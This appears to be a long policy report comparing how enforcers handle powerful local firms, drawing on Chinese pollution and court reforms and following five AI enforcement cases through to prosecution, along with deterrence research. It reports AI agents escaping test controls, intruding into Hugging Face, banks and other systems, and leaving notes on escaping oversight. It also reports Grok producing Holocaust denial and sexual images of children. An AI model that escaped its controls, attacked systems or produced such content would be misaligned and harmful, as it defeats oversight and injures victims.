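The city kept the problem from its superiors for 38 days, or 37 according to Hebei's vice-governor, quoted in the South China Morning Post. Sanlu had asked the government to help cover up the extent of the problem, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *China milk scandal firm asked for cover up help*. Once Beijing took over, police arrested 18 suspects in less than three weeks. By the end of September, more than 53,000 infants had fallen ill and four had died. The official count later reached about 300,000 ill and six dead. A court sentenced two men to death and others to up to life in prison, DW reported. The mayor and the city's party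 secretary lost their posts.

Zhao and Lim thought the city hid the problem because it relied on large firms for jobs and revenue. They wrote within weeks of the recall, mostly from press reports. Local protectionism was probably not the only cause. The Beijing Olympics opened on August 8, and officials at every level wanted to avoid a scandal. The national quality regulator had also exempted Sanlu from inspections because it was a leading brand.

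Still, the people who ended the silence were a foreign shareholder and a newspaper in another province. Shijiazhuang's leaders controlled neither of them.

### Inspectors from Beijing

After severe smog in 2013 and 2015, China's central government began sending teams to inspect provinces for about a month at a time. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) reports that between December 2015 and late 2017 the teams covered all of mainland China, punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable, and that 1,527 people were detained. The number of prosecutions may differ from the number of detentions, because Chinese police can hold polluters for up to 15 days without a criminal case.

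Karplus and Wu used readings from coal power plants to measure the effect of central government inspections. Sulphur dioxide concentrations fell by 25 to 27 percent during an inspection and returned to their earlier level about two months after the inspectors left. Plant managers evidently knew how to pollute less but lacked a lasting reason to do it. Pollution rebounded fastest at plants that answered to the central government itself.

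Other evaluations differ on what lasted. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found lasting improvements in city air, mainly reductions in sulphur dioxide and coarse dust. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found no significant effect on sulphur dioxide and called the inspections' overall effect "rather limited".

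Shen and colleagues asked whether the inspections ended special treatment for important firms, using data from 2014 to 2018 on factories with automatic smokestack monitors. Before the inspections, factories that produced a larger share of their city's industrial output broke emission limits more often than comparable factories. The authorities received the readings, so the difference can't be explained by their not knowing about the violations. After the inspections the difference disappeared, even between visits, when firms expected the teams to come back. This is compatible with the rebound at the coal plants, since big firms could have lost their privileges while firms in general returned to their earlier behavior.

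Pressure from above also tends to work only where superiors are monitoring. Local officials in China enforced water rules strictly against firms that the central government tracked and left other firms alone, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

### Moving control up a level

A more permanent remedy is to change who pays and appoints the enforcers. In 2016, China began turning county environmental bureaus into branches of the city bureau, which took over their budgets and staffing. Provincial bureaus gained the power to nominate the heads of city bureaus, although city governments kept some say in the choice.

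Li and colleagues compared counties that had made the change with counties that had not. After 24 weeks, the air quality index, which rises as air gets dirtier, was 25.1 percent lower in the counties that had changed, and their bureaus had become more likely to impose penalties. Zhu, Qiu and Liu, in *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources*, studied 271 cities and found that sulphur dioxide emissions fell by roughly 35 percent. They had only a year or two of data from after the change, and the emissions figures came from the government.

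Neither criminal prosecutions nor total investigations increased. Each air pollution penalty was followed by lower emissions after the reform but not before it, which suggests that firms had started to take penalties seriously. Bureaus may also have referred a larger share of serious violations while the number of violations fell. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that an agency can become more effective without sending more cases to prosecutors.

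The change meant that some county officials in Hebei spent at least a day a week travelling to the city to get documents stamped. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China’s centralisation of environmental oversight* makes the deeper objection that local governments can't be accountable for air quality if they don't control enforcement. China had put drug regulators under provincial control in 1998 and returned them to local governments by 2008, the year of the Sanlu scandal.

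After the court reform moved budgets and appointments to the province, the win rate of local companies sued by outsiders fell by 3.3 percentage points, or 7.3 percent, according to SCCEI's *Assessing the Economic Impact of Judicial Centralization in China*, a Stanford summary of the study. These figures imply that local companies had been winning about 45 percent of such cases. For firms with ties to the local government, the win rate fell by 15.8 percent. Among cases filed before the reform, Liu and colleagues found that the same judge favoured local firms less after it, so the change wasn't just the result of different people suing.

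These were civil cases between companies, so the effect on criminal trials may differ, though the limits are probably similar. Win rates fell by 5.3 points when the outsider came from the same province but by only 1.8 when it came from another. Firms connected to provincial or central government kept their advantage. Moving control up a level protects enforcers from officials below that level but not from those above it.

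China has also created courts and prosecutors' offices that cover several districts. Shanghai and Beijing each opened one of these courts, with a matching prosecutors' office, in December 2014. The courts hear cases, such as pollution and food safety crimes, that a single district might want to suppress. There is much less evidence on their results than on those of the wider court reform. Because the courts and prosecutors' offices both answer to city-wide authorities, they offer little protection when the city itself wants to shield a firm.

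### Where AI developers have home advantage

There is no public evidence that an official has dropped an AI case to protect a local developer. But the conditions that produced local protectionism exist wherever a few valuable companies cluster, and some AI companies already have a reputation for winning in their home courts. Liu and colleagues repeat figures from a Chinese web forum that ByteDance had won 98 percent of its cases in Beijing and Tencent 88 percent in Shenzhen, and both companies now build large AI models. Good lawyers and weak opponents could also explain these win rates.

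OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area. When California's governor vetoed the stricter safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, so the number is at most a hint of the state's economic interest.

The clearest example of mixed aims is OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was responsible for enforcing the law against the company and also bargained to keep it in the state. The restructuring gave OpenAI's business a more conventional corporate form, and Bonta had the power to challenge it because OpenAI began as a charity. He let it go ahead after a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization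 Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the concessions: OpenAI would use its charitable assets for their proper purpose, make safety a priority, and remain in California.

Later events suggest that this did not make Bonta reluctant to act against the company. He opened an investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and sued in November 2026, as announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The 2025 deal may even have helped, since it included binding security commitments, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Drecksler, 2026). The fact that the suit is civil is weak evidence of favouritism, because existing criminal offences fit the intrusion badly.

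The nearest American equivalent to Shijiazhuang's officials is probably a county district attorney, who answers to voters where the company employs people and pays rent. Other states provide a check, because New York's and Illinois's AI laws apply to developers based elsewhere and the two states' attorneys general have fewer local jobs at stake.

### Home regulators in Europe

The EU's data protection law gives most cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base. For many American technology companies that is Ireland, where a handful of multinationals pay a large share of corporate tax. The Irish regulator drafts a decision, regulators in other countries can object, and a European board settles any dispute.

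In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and after the European Data Protection Board intervened in 2021 the fine was €225 million. In July 2022 the regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but in 2023 the board ordered one, which was €1.2 billion. Although the differences may reflect honest legal disagreement, and the Irish regulator has issued several of Europe's largest privacy fines, both increases came from officials outside the company's host country.

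The AI Act avoids this arrangement for general-purpose models because the AI Office supervises them for the whole EU. If the pattern in the Chinese studies holds, the office should be protected from any one country's interests but more exposed to pressure at the European level. The EU has already faced such pressure. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on these models while the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were trying to compete with American companies. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hit American companies. It is too early to know whether either kind of pressure will change an AI Office decision, because the office's powers to fine general-purpose developers only began in August 2026. Any criminal case would still go to a national prosecutor.

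### Pressure from Washington

The president appoints US attorneys and can dismiss them, so federal priorities reach prosecutors directly. In September 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, but said he did not think it was the Justice Department's role to regulate AI (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). That position leaves room for fraud cases but much less for referrals based on breaches of safety rules.

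In December 2025 Trump also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A California official with evidence that a developer had lied in a safety filing would therefore be asking for help from a department told to challenge laws like the one that required the filing. A federal prosecutor might still take the case, since lying to investors or customers can be a federal crime, but the official would have good reason to try a state prosecutor first.

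Congress could go further and override the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would do so, require developers to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. They had not published the text. If such a law ended the state reporting duties, state prosecutors could still charge general crimes, but they would lose filings that might reveal those crimes. If developers reported to a federal agency instead, knowingly lying to it would be a federal felony, but prosecutors who answer to the president would decide whether to charge anyone.

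### Overzealous enforcers

Officials have little to lose by pursuing a company based far away. Some Chinese police forces, for example, have crossed provincial borders to seize companies' money. US state attorneys general don't keep the fines, but most are elected, and suing a famous out-of-state company brings them publicity and puts few local jobs at risk.

When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, at least eight other states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbots (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). More than a dozen states had joined an Alabama-led investigation of the intrusion, according to Drecksler. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

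This argument has some merit. If agents sometimes escape controls at all the leading developers, heavily punishing the one whose incident became public may teach the others to keep quiet. But a shared technical problem doesn't excuse a company's own decisions about it. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If California can prove that, the fair question is whether other developers made the same choices and whether officials are investigating them too. Drecksler reports that Bonta has promised to watch the wider industry.

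Overlapping cases can also add up to more punishment than any one enforcer would think fair. American law does little to prevent this, even in criminal cases. In *Heath v. Alabama* (1985), the Supreme Court let Alabama prosecute a man for a murder he had already pleaded guilty to in Georgia, because each state is a separate sovereign.

States can reduce the duplication by investigating together, as they often do in consumer cases, with one set of document demands and one settlement. A joint investigation also guards against local protectionism, because the other states can carry on if the home state loses interest. California's SB 53 makes joint investigations needlessly harder because its list of bodies that may receive incident reports does not mention other states' attorneys general, a limit that New York's law does not have.

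## Five AI cases followed through the stages

Of the five best-documented cases against AI companies since 2023, only one has produced a criminal charge. In November 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, admitted that it had sent a false crash report to a federal regulator. The other four cases, against OpenAI, Snap, the facial recognition company Clearview AI, and the social network X and its chatbot Grok, are still at an earlier stage or seem to have ended there.

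### Cruise's crash report

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, required companies to report serious crashes involving automated cars within a day and to update the report ten days later. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for the company. Cruise left the dragging out of both its first report and the update.

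Regulators learned of the dragging from Cruise's own video. Cruise staff tried to play it at meetings on October 3, but the internet connection was poor and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it saw only the first part of the footage and learned the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

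NHTSA settled its civil case against Cruise for $1.5 million in September 2024. Six weeks later, federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged the company with one felony count of falsifying a record to impede a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the facts, agreed to a $500,000 fine and signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which requires a safety compliance programme and regular reports to prosecutors. In the EU, the civil penalty might have blocked the criminal one.

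It isn't public whether NHTSA made a formal referral. The Transportation Department's inspector general has agents who investigate crimes, much like the EPA's, and they worked on the case with the prosecutors.

Intent should have been the hardest element to prove, because the offence requires a purpose of impeding the investigation, and Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise's staff set out to mislead anyone. A jury might have agreed. But Cruise had filed a dated form that omitted the worst fact about the crash while a hundred employees knew that fact, and the company had little to gain from a trial because it hoped to get its permits back.

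No individual faced charges. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than a month after the agreement. The agreement, including the company's promise to report crashes honestly, runs until November 2027, though the company no longer has a robotaxi service.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They got into five customer datasets.

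Hugging Face, the victim, detected the breach and announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified its own models on July 21. The complaint by the California Attorney General's Office says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had received an alert, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

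State officials acted fairly quickly to protect the evidence. Two weeks after the disclosure, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident, including any notes the agent had left for "future versions of itself" on how to escape the company's controls (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). By then, about three weeks had passed since the intrusion, and a company with a short retention period could have overwritten some logs. It is unknown whether OpenAI lost any.

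The states described the incident less accurately. OpenAI was testing the models internally, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. Alabama called the incident a "massive" data breach. The distinction between testing and release matters legally because many AI rules apply only once a company has put a model on the market.

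Compulsory demands came more slowly. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 21 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In September a Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry, and its chair, Josh Hawley, wrote to Altman, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). California served its subpoena on September 30, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

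### California's civil suit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's charitable and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights the whole community shares. He wants court orders to change how the company works, civil penalties, and any profits from the alleged violations.

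According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had made only 27 of those incidents public. The complaint also describes intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health records, and one attack in which agents obtained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

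Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, which is less than Cruise paid. But in cases about misleading statements, California courts often count one violation per victim. If a million people had relied on a false safety promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant, and the judge could set any lower amount.

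The title of Bonta's complaint names an unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, both much older than California's AI companies. He did not use SB 53, an AI law with higher maximum penalties. A state official had already testified that the intrusion fell below that law's reporting threshold.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. The company answered the subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, as Boone reported. Even if Bonta's account is accurate, this probably isn't a crime. Withholding documents is different from forging or destroying them, and the usual remedy is to ask a judge to order the company to comply. If the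 lawsuit turns up a deleted log or a false answer, that assessment would change, and Bonta's office could bring some charges itself.

The Hugging Face case has stopped at classification, at least for now. No federal or state prosecutor has announced a charge over the attack. Officials knew of a serious computer intrusion and chose a civil suit, most likely because the criminal law on intrusion depends on what a person intended.

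### Arizona and the banks

Arizona is the only state known to be treating rogue AI agents as a criminal matter. On November 18 its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". The investigation is separate from the Hugging Face matter. Mayes would not name the other companies or the banks, and an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to charges, according to *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

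Mayes's office can investigate crimes itself, so no regulator had to refer the case. The office is also suing OpenAI in a civil case over the safety of ChatGPT (Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). The two cases seem to rest on different facts, which makes it easier to pursue both at once.

Mayes said the office is examining whether companies are breaking state law on an ongoing basis. That wording may mean the office will argue, as the lawyer Elimu Kajunju did, that a company can't claim to be surprised after repeated incidents. This is a guess, because no facts about the banks are public.

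### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office has held enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it documents voluntarily after the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Anthropic received one because its models had also got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Cohen and colleagues describe.

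Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is plausible, since a developer that must reduce the risks of its most powerful models can hardly ignore what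 they do before release. However, the exemption's wording favours the companies more than its purpose does.

Whatever the answer, the Commission can go no further than a fine.

### Grok and X in France

The Paris prosecutor's case against X began in January 2025 with two reports, one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and one from a senior cybersecurity official at a public institution. Both suspected that someone had manipulated X's recommendation algorithm. In July 2025 the prosecutor's office gave the case to the gendarmerie. X called the investigation political and refused to hand over its algorithm.

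The prosecutor then received much simpler evidence. In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection with Zyklon B, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. Several ministers reported the post to the prosecutor under Article 40, which requires French officials to report crimes, and the prosecutor expanded the investigation to include it.

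Around the turn of the year, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request, and some of the resulting images showed children. On January 2, 2026, three ministers reported the images to the prosecutor and alerted Arcom, the media regulator that enforces the EU's rules on online platforms in France. The European Commission opened an administrative case about Grok later that month.

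On February 3 French investigators searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The suspected offences by then included complicity in spreading sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes, Holocaust denial, illegal extraction of data and tampering with a computer system. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20, but Musk did not attend. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the US Justice Department had refused to help the French investigators.

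The search came 13 months after the first report, but only a month after the report on the undressed images. Prosecutors could move fast on the images because anyone could see them on X and the criminal code already covered them. They did not need a company's logs to know that a crime had probably taken place.

Investigators do need the logs, or similar records, to prove who is responsible. Complicity usually requires someone to have knowingly helped, so they must find out who at X or xAI, the Musk company that built Grok, knew what the chatbot was producing and left it running. Much of that evidence is in the United States, so the French authorities depend on American co-operation to get it. There has been no trial so far.

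### Snap's My AI

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. Reporters and researchers who posed as teenagers soon got it to advise them on hiding alcohol and on having sex with an adult. On January 16, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about My AI's risks to young users.

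The referral was civil, though the announcement makes it look criminal. The FTC generally has to offer the Justice Department any case in which it wants civil penalties, and can file the case itself if the department doesn't take it within 45 days. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement with the FTC about its disappearing messages. The FTC did not publish the complaint, and it acknowledged that it doesn't usually announce referrals.

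The three Democratic commissioners approved the referral without the two Republicans, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans, dissented, arguing that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Snap also raised free speech concerns and said the complaint rested on inaccuracies. Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chair on January 20.

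In the nearly two years since, neither the Justice Department nor the FTC has announced a lawsuit. Officials of the new administration controlled both routes to court, and one of them had already opposed the case in writing. The First Amendment argument may have been right, but outsiders can't judge it without the complaint. Chinese and French rules require prosecutors to give the agency a written reason when they drop a criminal referral.

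Other authorities pursued parts of the matter. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Snap, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, but as part of a study rather than an enforcement case. Utah sued Snap in June 2025 and included My AI in its claims. Britain's privacy regulator had issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 over Snap's failure to assess My AI's risks to children, and closed the case in May 2024 after Snap wrote a better assessment.

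### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Privacy groups then complained to European data protection regulators, which decided quickly for cases of this kind.

| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
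| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The European fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview has not paid them. In March 2025, a court in Chicago approved a settlement of American privacy claims that gave the claimants a 23 percent stake in Clearview. The parties valued that stake at about $52 million, which puts the whole company at about $225 million and the European fines at nearly half of its value. But Clearview has no office or known assets in the EU, and American courts don't generally collect foreign governments' fines. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and so far it has not been enforced.

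When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. On October 28, 2025, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Austrian law punishes some deliberate misuse of personal data for unlawful gain with up to a year in prison. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, pointed out that prosecutors already run cross-border cases over crimes as minor as bicycle theft.

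An Austrian court couldn't easily collect money from Clearview either. But a conviction or arrest warrant would apply to individual managers, and those who want to travel to Europe would have to take it seriously even if the United States never extradited them. Prosecutors would still have to prove that each manager meant to make an unlawful gain. The defence would include Clearview's view that European law doesn't apply to it, but that argument gets weaker each time a regulator rejects it.

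Oddly, a private group filed the complaint, although Austrian law, like France's Article 40, requires public authorities to report suspected crimes within their field. Austria's data protection authority had found Clearview's processing unlawful in 2023 but had not fined the company. Either the authority didn't suspect a crime, or it reported one without saying so. Austrian prosecutors have not announced a charge.

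### Who noticed, who referred and on what charge

Arizona's investigation has its own row because it concerns different events from the Hugging Face case.

| Case | Who noticed | Who took it to prosecutors | Suspected offence | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Regulators, from the company's video | Not public; the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated | False record in a federal investigation | Charge and deferred prosecution agreement |
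| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The victim | Nobody known, though the FBI received an alert | None charged; civil claims of unfair competition and nuisance | Civil suit; possible EU case |
| OpenAI and others, banks | Not public | Nobody needed to | Not stated | Criminal investigation |
| Grok and X | Users and officials, from public posts | Ministers, a member of parliament and a cybersecurity official | Complicity in illegal images, Holocaust denial, data offences | Search and summonses |
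| Snap | The FTC, in a compliance check | The FTC, as a civil referral | None; the complaint is unpublished | No lawsuit known |
| Clearview AI | A newspaper, then privacy groups | noyb | Misuse of personal data for gain | Complaint with prosecutors |

None of the cases whose origins are public began with a company reporting its own violation, although the frontier AI laws mostly rely on self-reporting. Cruise did report its crash, but its crime was filing a false report.

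The two cases that got furthest, Cruise and Grok, both rest on evidence a prosecutor can show in court, either a form with a missing sentence or an image that is illegal in itself. The OpenAI case has no such evidence. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, which is worse than Cruise's omission by any ordinary measure, but careless testing is not a crime, and OpenAI had no duty to file a report that it could have falsified.

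NHTSA's rule requires companies to report a wide class of crashes, whether or not they think a crash reveals a catastrophic risk. If California had a similar rule for every loss of control over an agent, OpenAI would have owed the state more than 80 reports. A missing or false report would have given Bonta a straightforward case, and a knowingly false one could have been referred to a prosecutor. The drawback would be many reports about trivial events, which is also a fair criticism of NHTSA's rule.

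In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing most of them by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued him at the same time. Nate put nobody in danger, but the case led to a criminal charge and the OpenAI case hasn't, because lying to investors is a crime that prosecutors know well.

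How quickly a case moved depended less on its strength than on who had to agree. California sued OpenAI within four months of the company's disclosure, and one office made the whole decision. Snap's case needed the agreement of a second set of officials and has not advanced in 23 months. Clearview's case has passed through regulators in at least five countries, none of which has a way to collect the fines.

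### Has any AI oversight body made a criminal referral?

No body set up to oversee AI had publicly made a criminal referral by early December 2026. A confidential referral is possible, but there is no sign of one in any of these cases.

The French case comes closest to a criminal referral by a dedicated AI regulator. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, was one of the three ministers who referred Grok's images to prosecutors, but a minister makes policy and doesn't run a regulator. The FTC's referral of Snap was civil. The attorneys general of Arizona and Florida opened their criminal investigations themselves. NHTSA has regulated car safety since 1970 and isn't a dedicated AI regulator.

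Reading much into the zero would be unfair. The AI Office has had its powers for four months and first used them to ask questions. California's Office of Emergency Services has few powers to investigate, and New York's office does not start receiving incident reports until January 1, 2027.

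## Whether the threat of prosecution deters

The lack of referrals from AI oversight bodies matters most if developers would break the rules without the threat of prosecution. Nobody has tested whether they would. The available research is on burglars, factories and coal mines, and some of it applies to AI companies better than the rest.

### Becker's model

Most work on deterrence starts from the economist Becker's model in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), in which a person commits a crime if it is worth more to them than the alternatives, after allowing for the expected punishment. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the chance of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine is an expected loss of $100,000. A developer that would earn $5 million by skipping a promised test would therefore skip it, even if the fine were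 certain.

The same calculation can be done for prison. Nine of OSHA's 1,242 deadly wilful violations led to prison, and the maximum sentence is six months, so an employer's expected sentence was a little over a day. Doubling the maximum would have added another day. Referring every case might have raised the expected sentence to about two weeks, if we make the generous assumption that prosecutors would have treated the extra cases like the ones they received.

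In Becker's model, how well a punishment deters people depends partly on their attitude to risk. Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size only on people who are indifferent to risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance, and people who dislike it respond more to the size. A company's founder and its head lawyer could therefore react differently to the same law if one enjoys risk and the other dislikes it.

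Becker also explained that governments are tempted to catch few offenders and punish them harshly because catching people takes police and courts, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. California has ruled out this approach for AI by capping the penalties in SB 53.

### Certainty and severity

Decades of research on ordinary crime suggest that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. *Deterrence*, a review by the criminologist Nagin, found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. In Florida, punishments become much harsher at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts, but offending barely falls at that age. By contrast, studies consistently find that crime falls when more police are on the streets.

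Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment depends on the chances at every stage of a case, and that nearly all the evidence concerns the first stage, being caught. A higher referral rate would raise the share of caught offenders who go to court, and the evidence doesn't show whether that would deter anyone.

For the threat of prosecution to deter, being caught still has to lead to something unpleasant. Nagin describes an experiment in which courts tried different ways of getting people to pay overdue fines, and the imminent threat of even a short time in jail worked very well. Those people knew what they had to do and what would happen if they didn't. A developer that has received a written order with a deadline is in a similar position, so the experiment gives some support for making it a crime to defy a regulator, as Ireland's AI bill does. The situation is very different for a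 developer that doesn't know whether anyone will notice a skipped test.

Evidence from street crime is an imperfect guide to how companies respond to the threat of prosecution. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. Nagin reports that robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, presumably because police patrols had never done much to prevent fraud. Companies also have lawyers who can read the penalty clauses, so they may respond more to the size of a fine than a burglar does to the length of a sentence.

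### Workplace inspections

The best evidence on firms comes from American workplace safety, because OSHA and its Californian counterpart chose some inspection sites at random. Without random selection, inspected firms look worse than others because inspectors usually go where the problems are.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* | 409 randomly inspected Californian firms and 409 similar firms, 1996–2006 | 9.4% fewer injuries (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%); injury costs down 26% |
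| The same team's federal trial, main analysis, as summarised by Arnold Ventures, which funded it | 13,251 dangerous workplaces in a lottery for inspections, 2001–2010 | 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected sites over about four years |
| Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* | The same federal programme, different analysis | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |

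In the Californian study, the state picked firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from. They built a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region, so the study was not a full experiment, and a Department of Labor review rated its evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

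The federal trial was stronger, and its estimate was smaller. The researchers had chosen the main analysis in advance. If inspections had no effect, a difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. The 4 percent estimate is probably a little low, because inspectors visited about a quarter of the comparison sites within the next three years. The 9 percent estimate came from an analysis the researchers had not chosen in advance. The true effect is probably between the two.

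Inspections are good value even at the lower figure. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which sites to inspect.

Hardly any of these inspections could have led to a prosecution, since the main crime OSHA enforces requires a death. Firms became safer even though the worst likely outcome was a modest fine. But inspectors also point out hazards that managers hadn't noticed, so part of the improvement may have come from advice rather than fear. The benefit of advice would carry over poorly to AI, where the company usually understands its system better than the inspector does.

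### Publicity

In 2009 OSHA's regional offices began sending press releases to local newspapers about employers whose penalties reached about $40,000. Two regions had done this since 2002. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A firm fined $39,000 is much like one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in a press release, so any later difference in how neighbouring firms behaved should be due to the publicity.

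After OSHA publicised a firm's violations in a press release, other firms in the same industry and within five kilometres committed 73 percent fewer violations, according to Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. At $3,400 each, those inspections would have cost more than $700,000.

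The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong. Johnson argues that bad publicity gives workers a reason to make demands, and that employers improve safety to avoid those demands. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) also reported larger effects where local newspapers were healthy.

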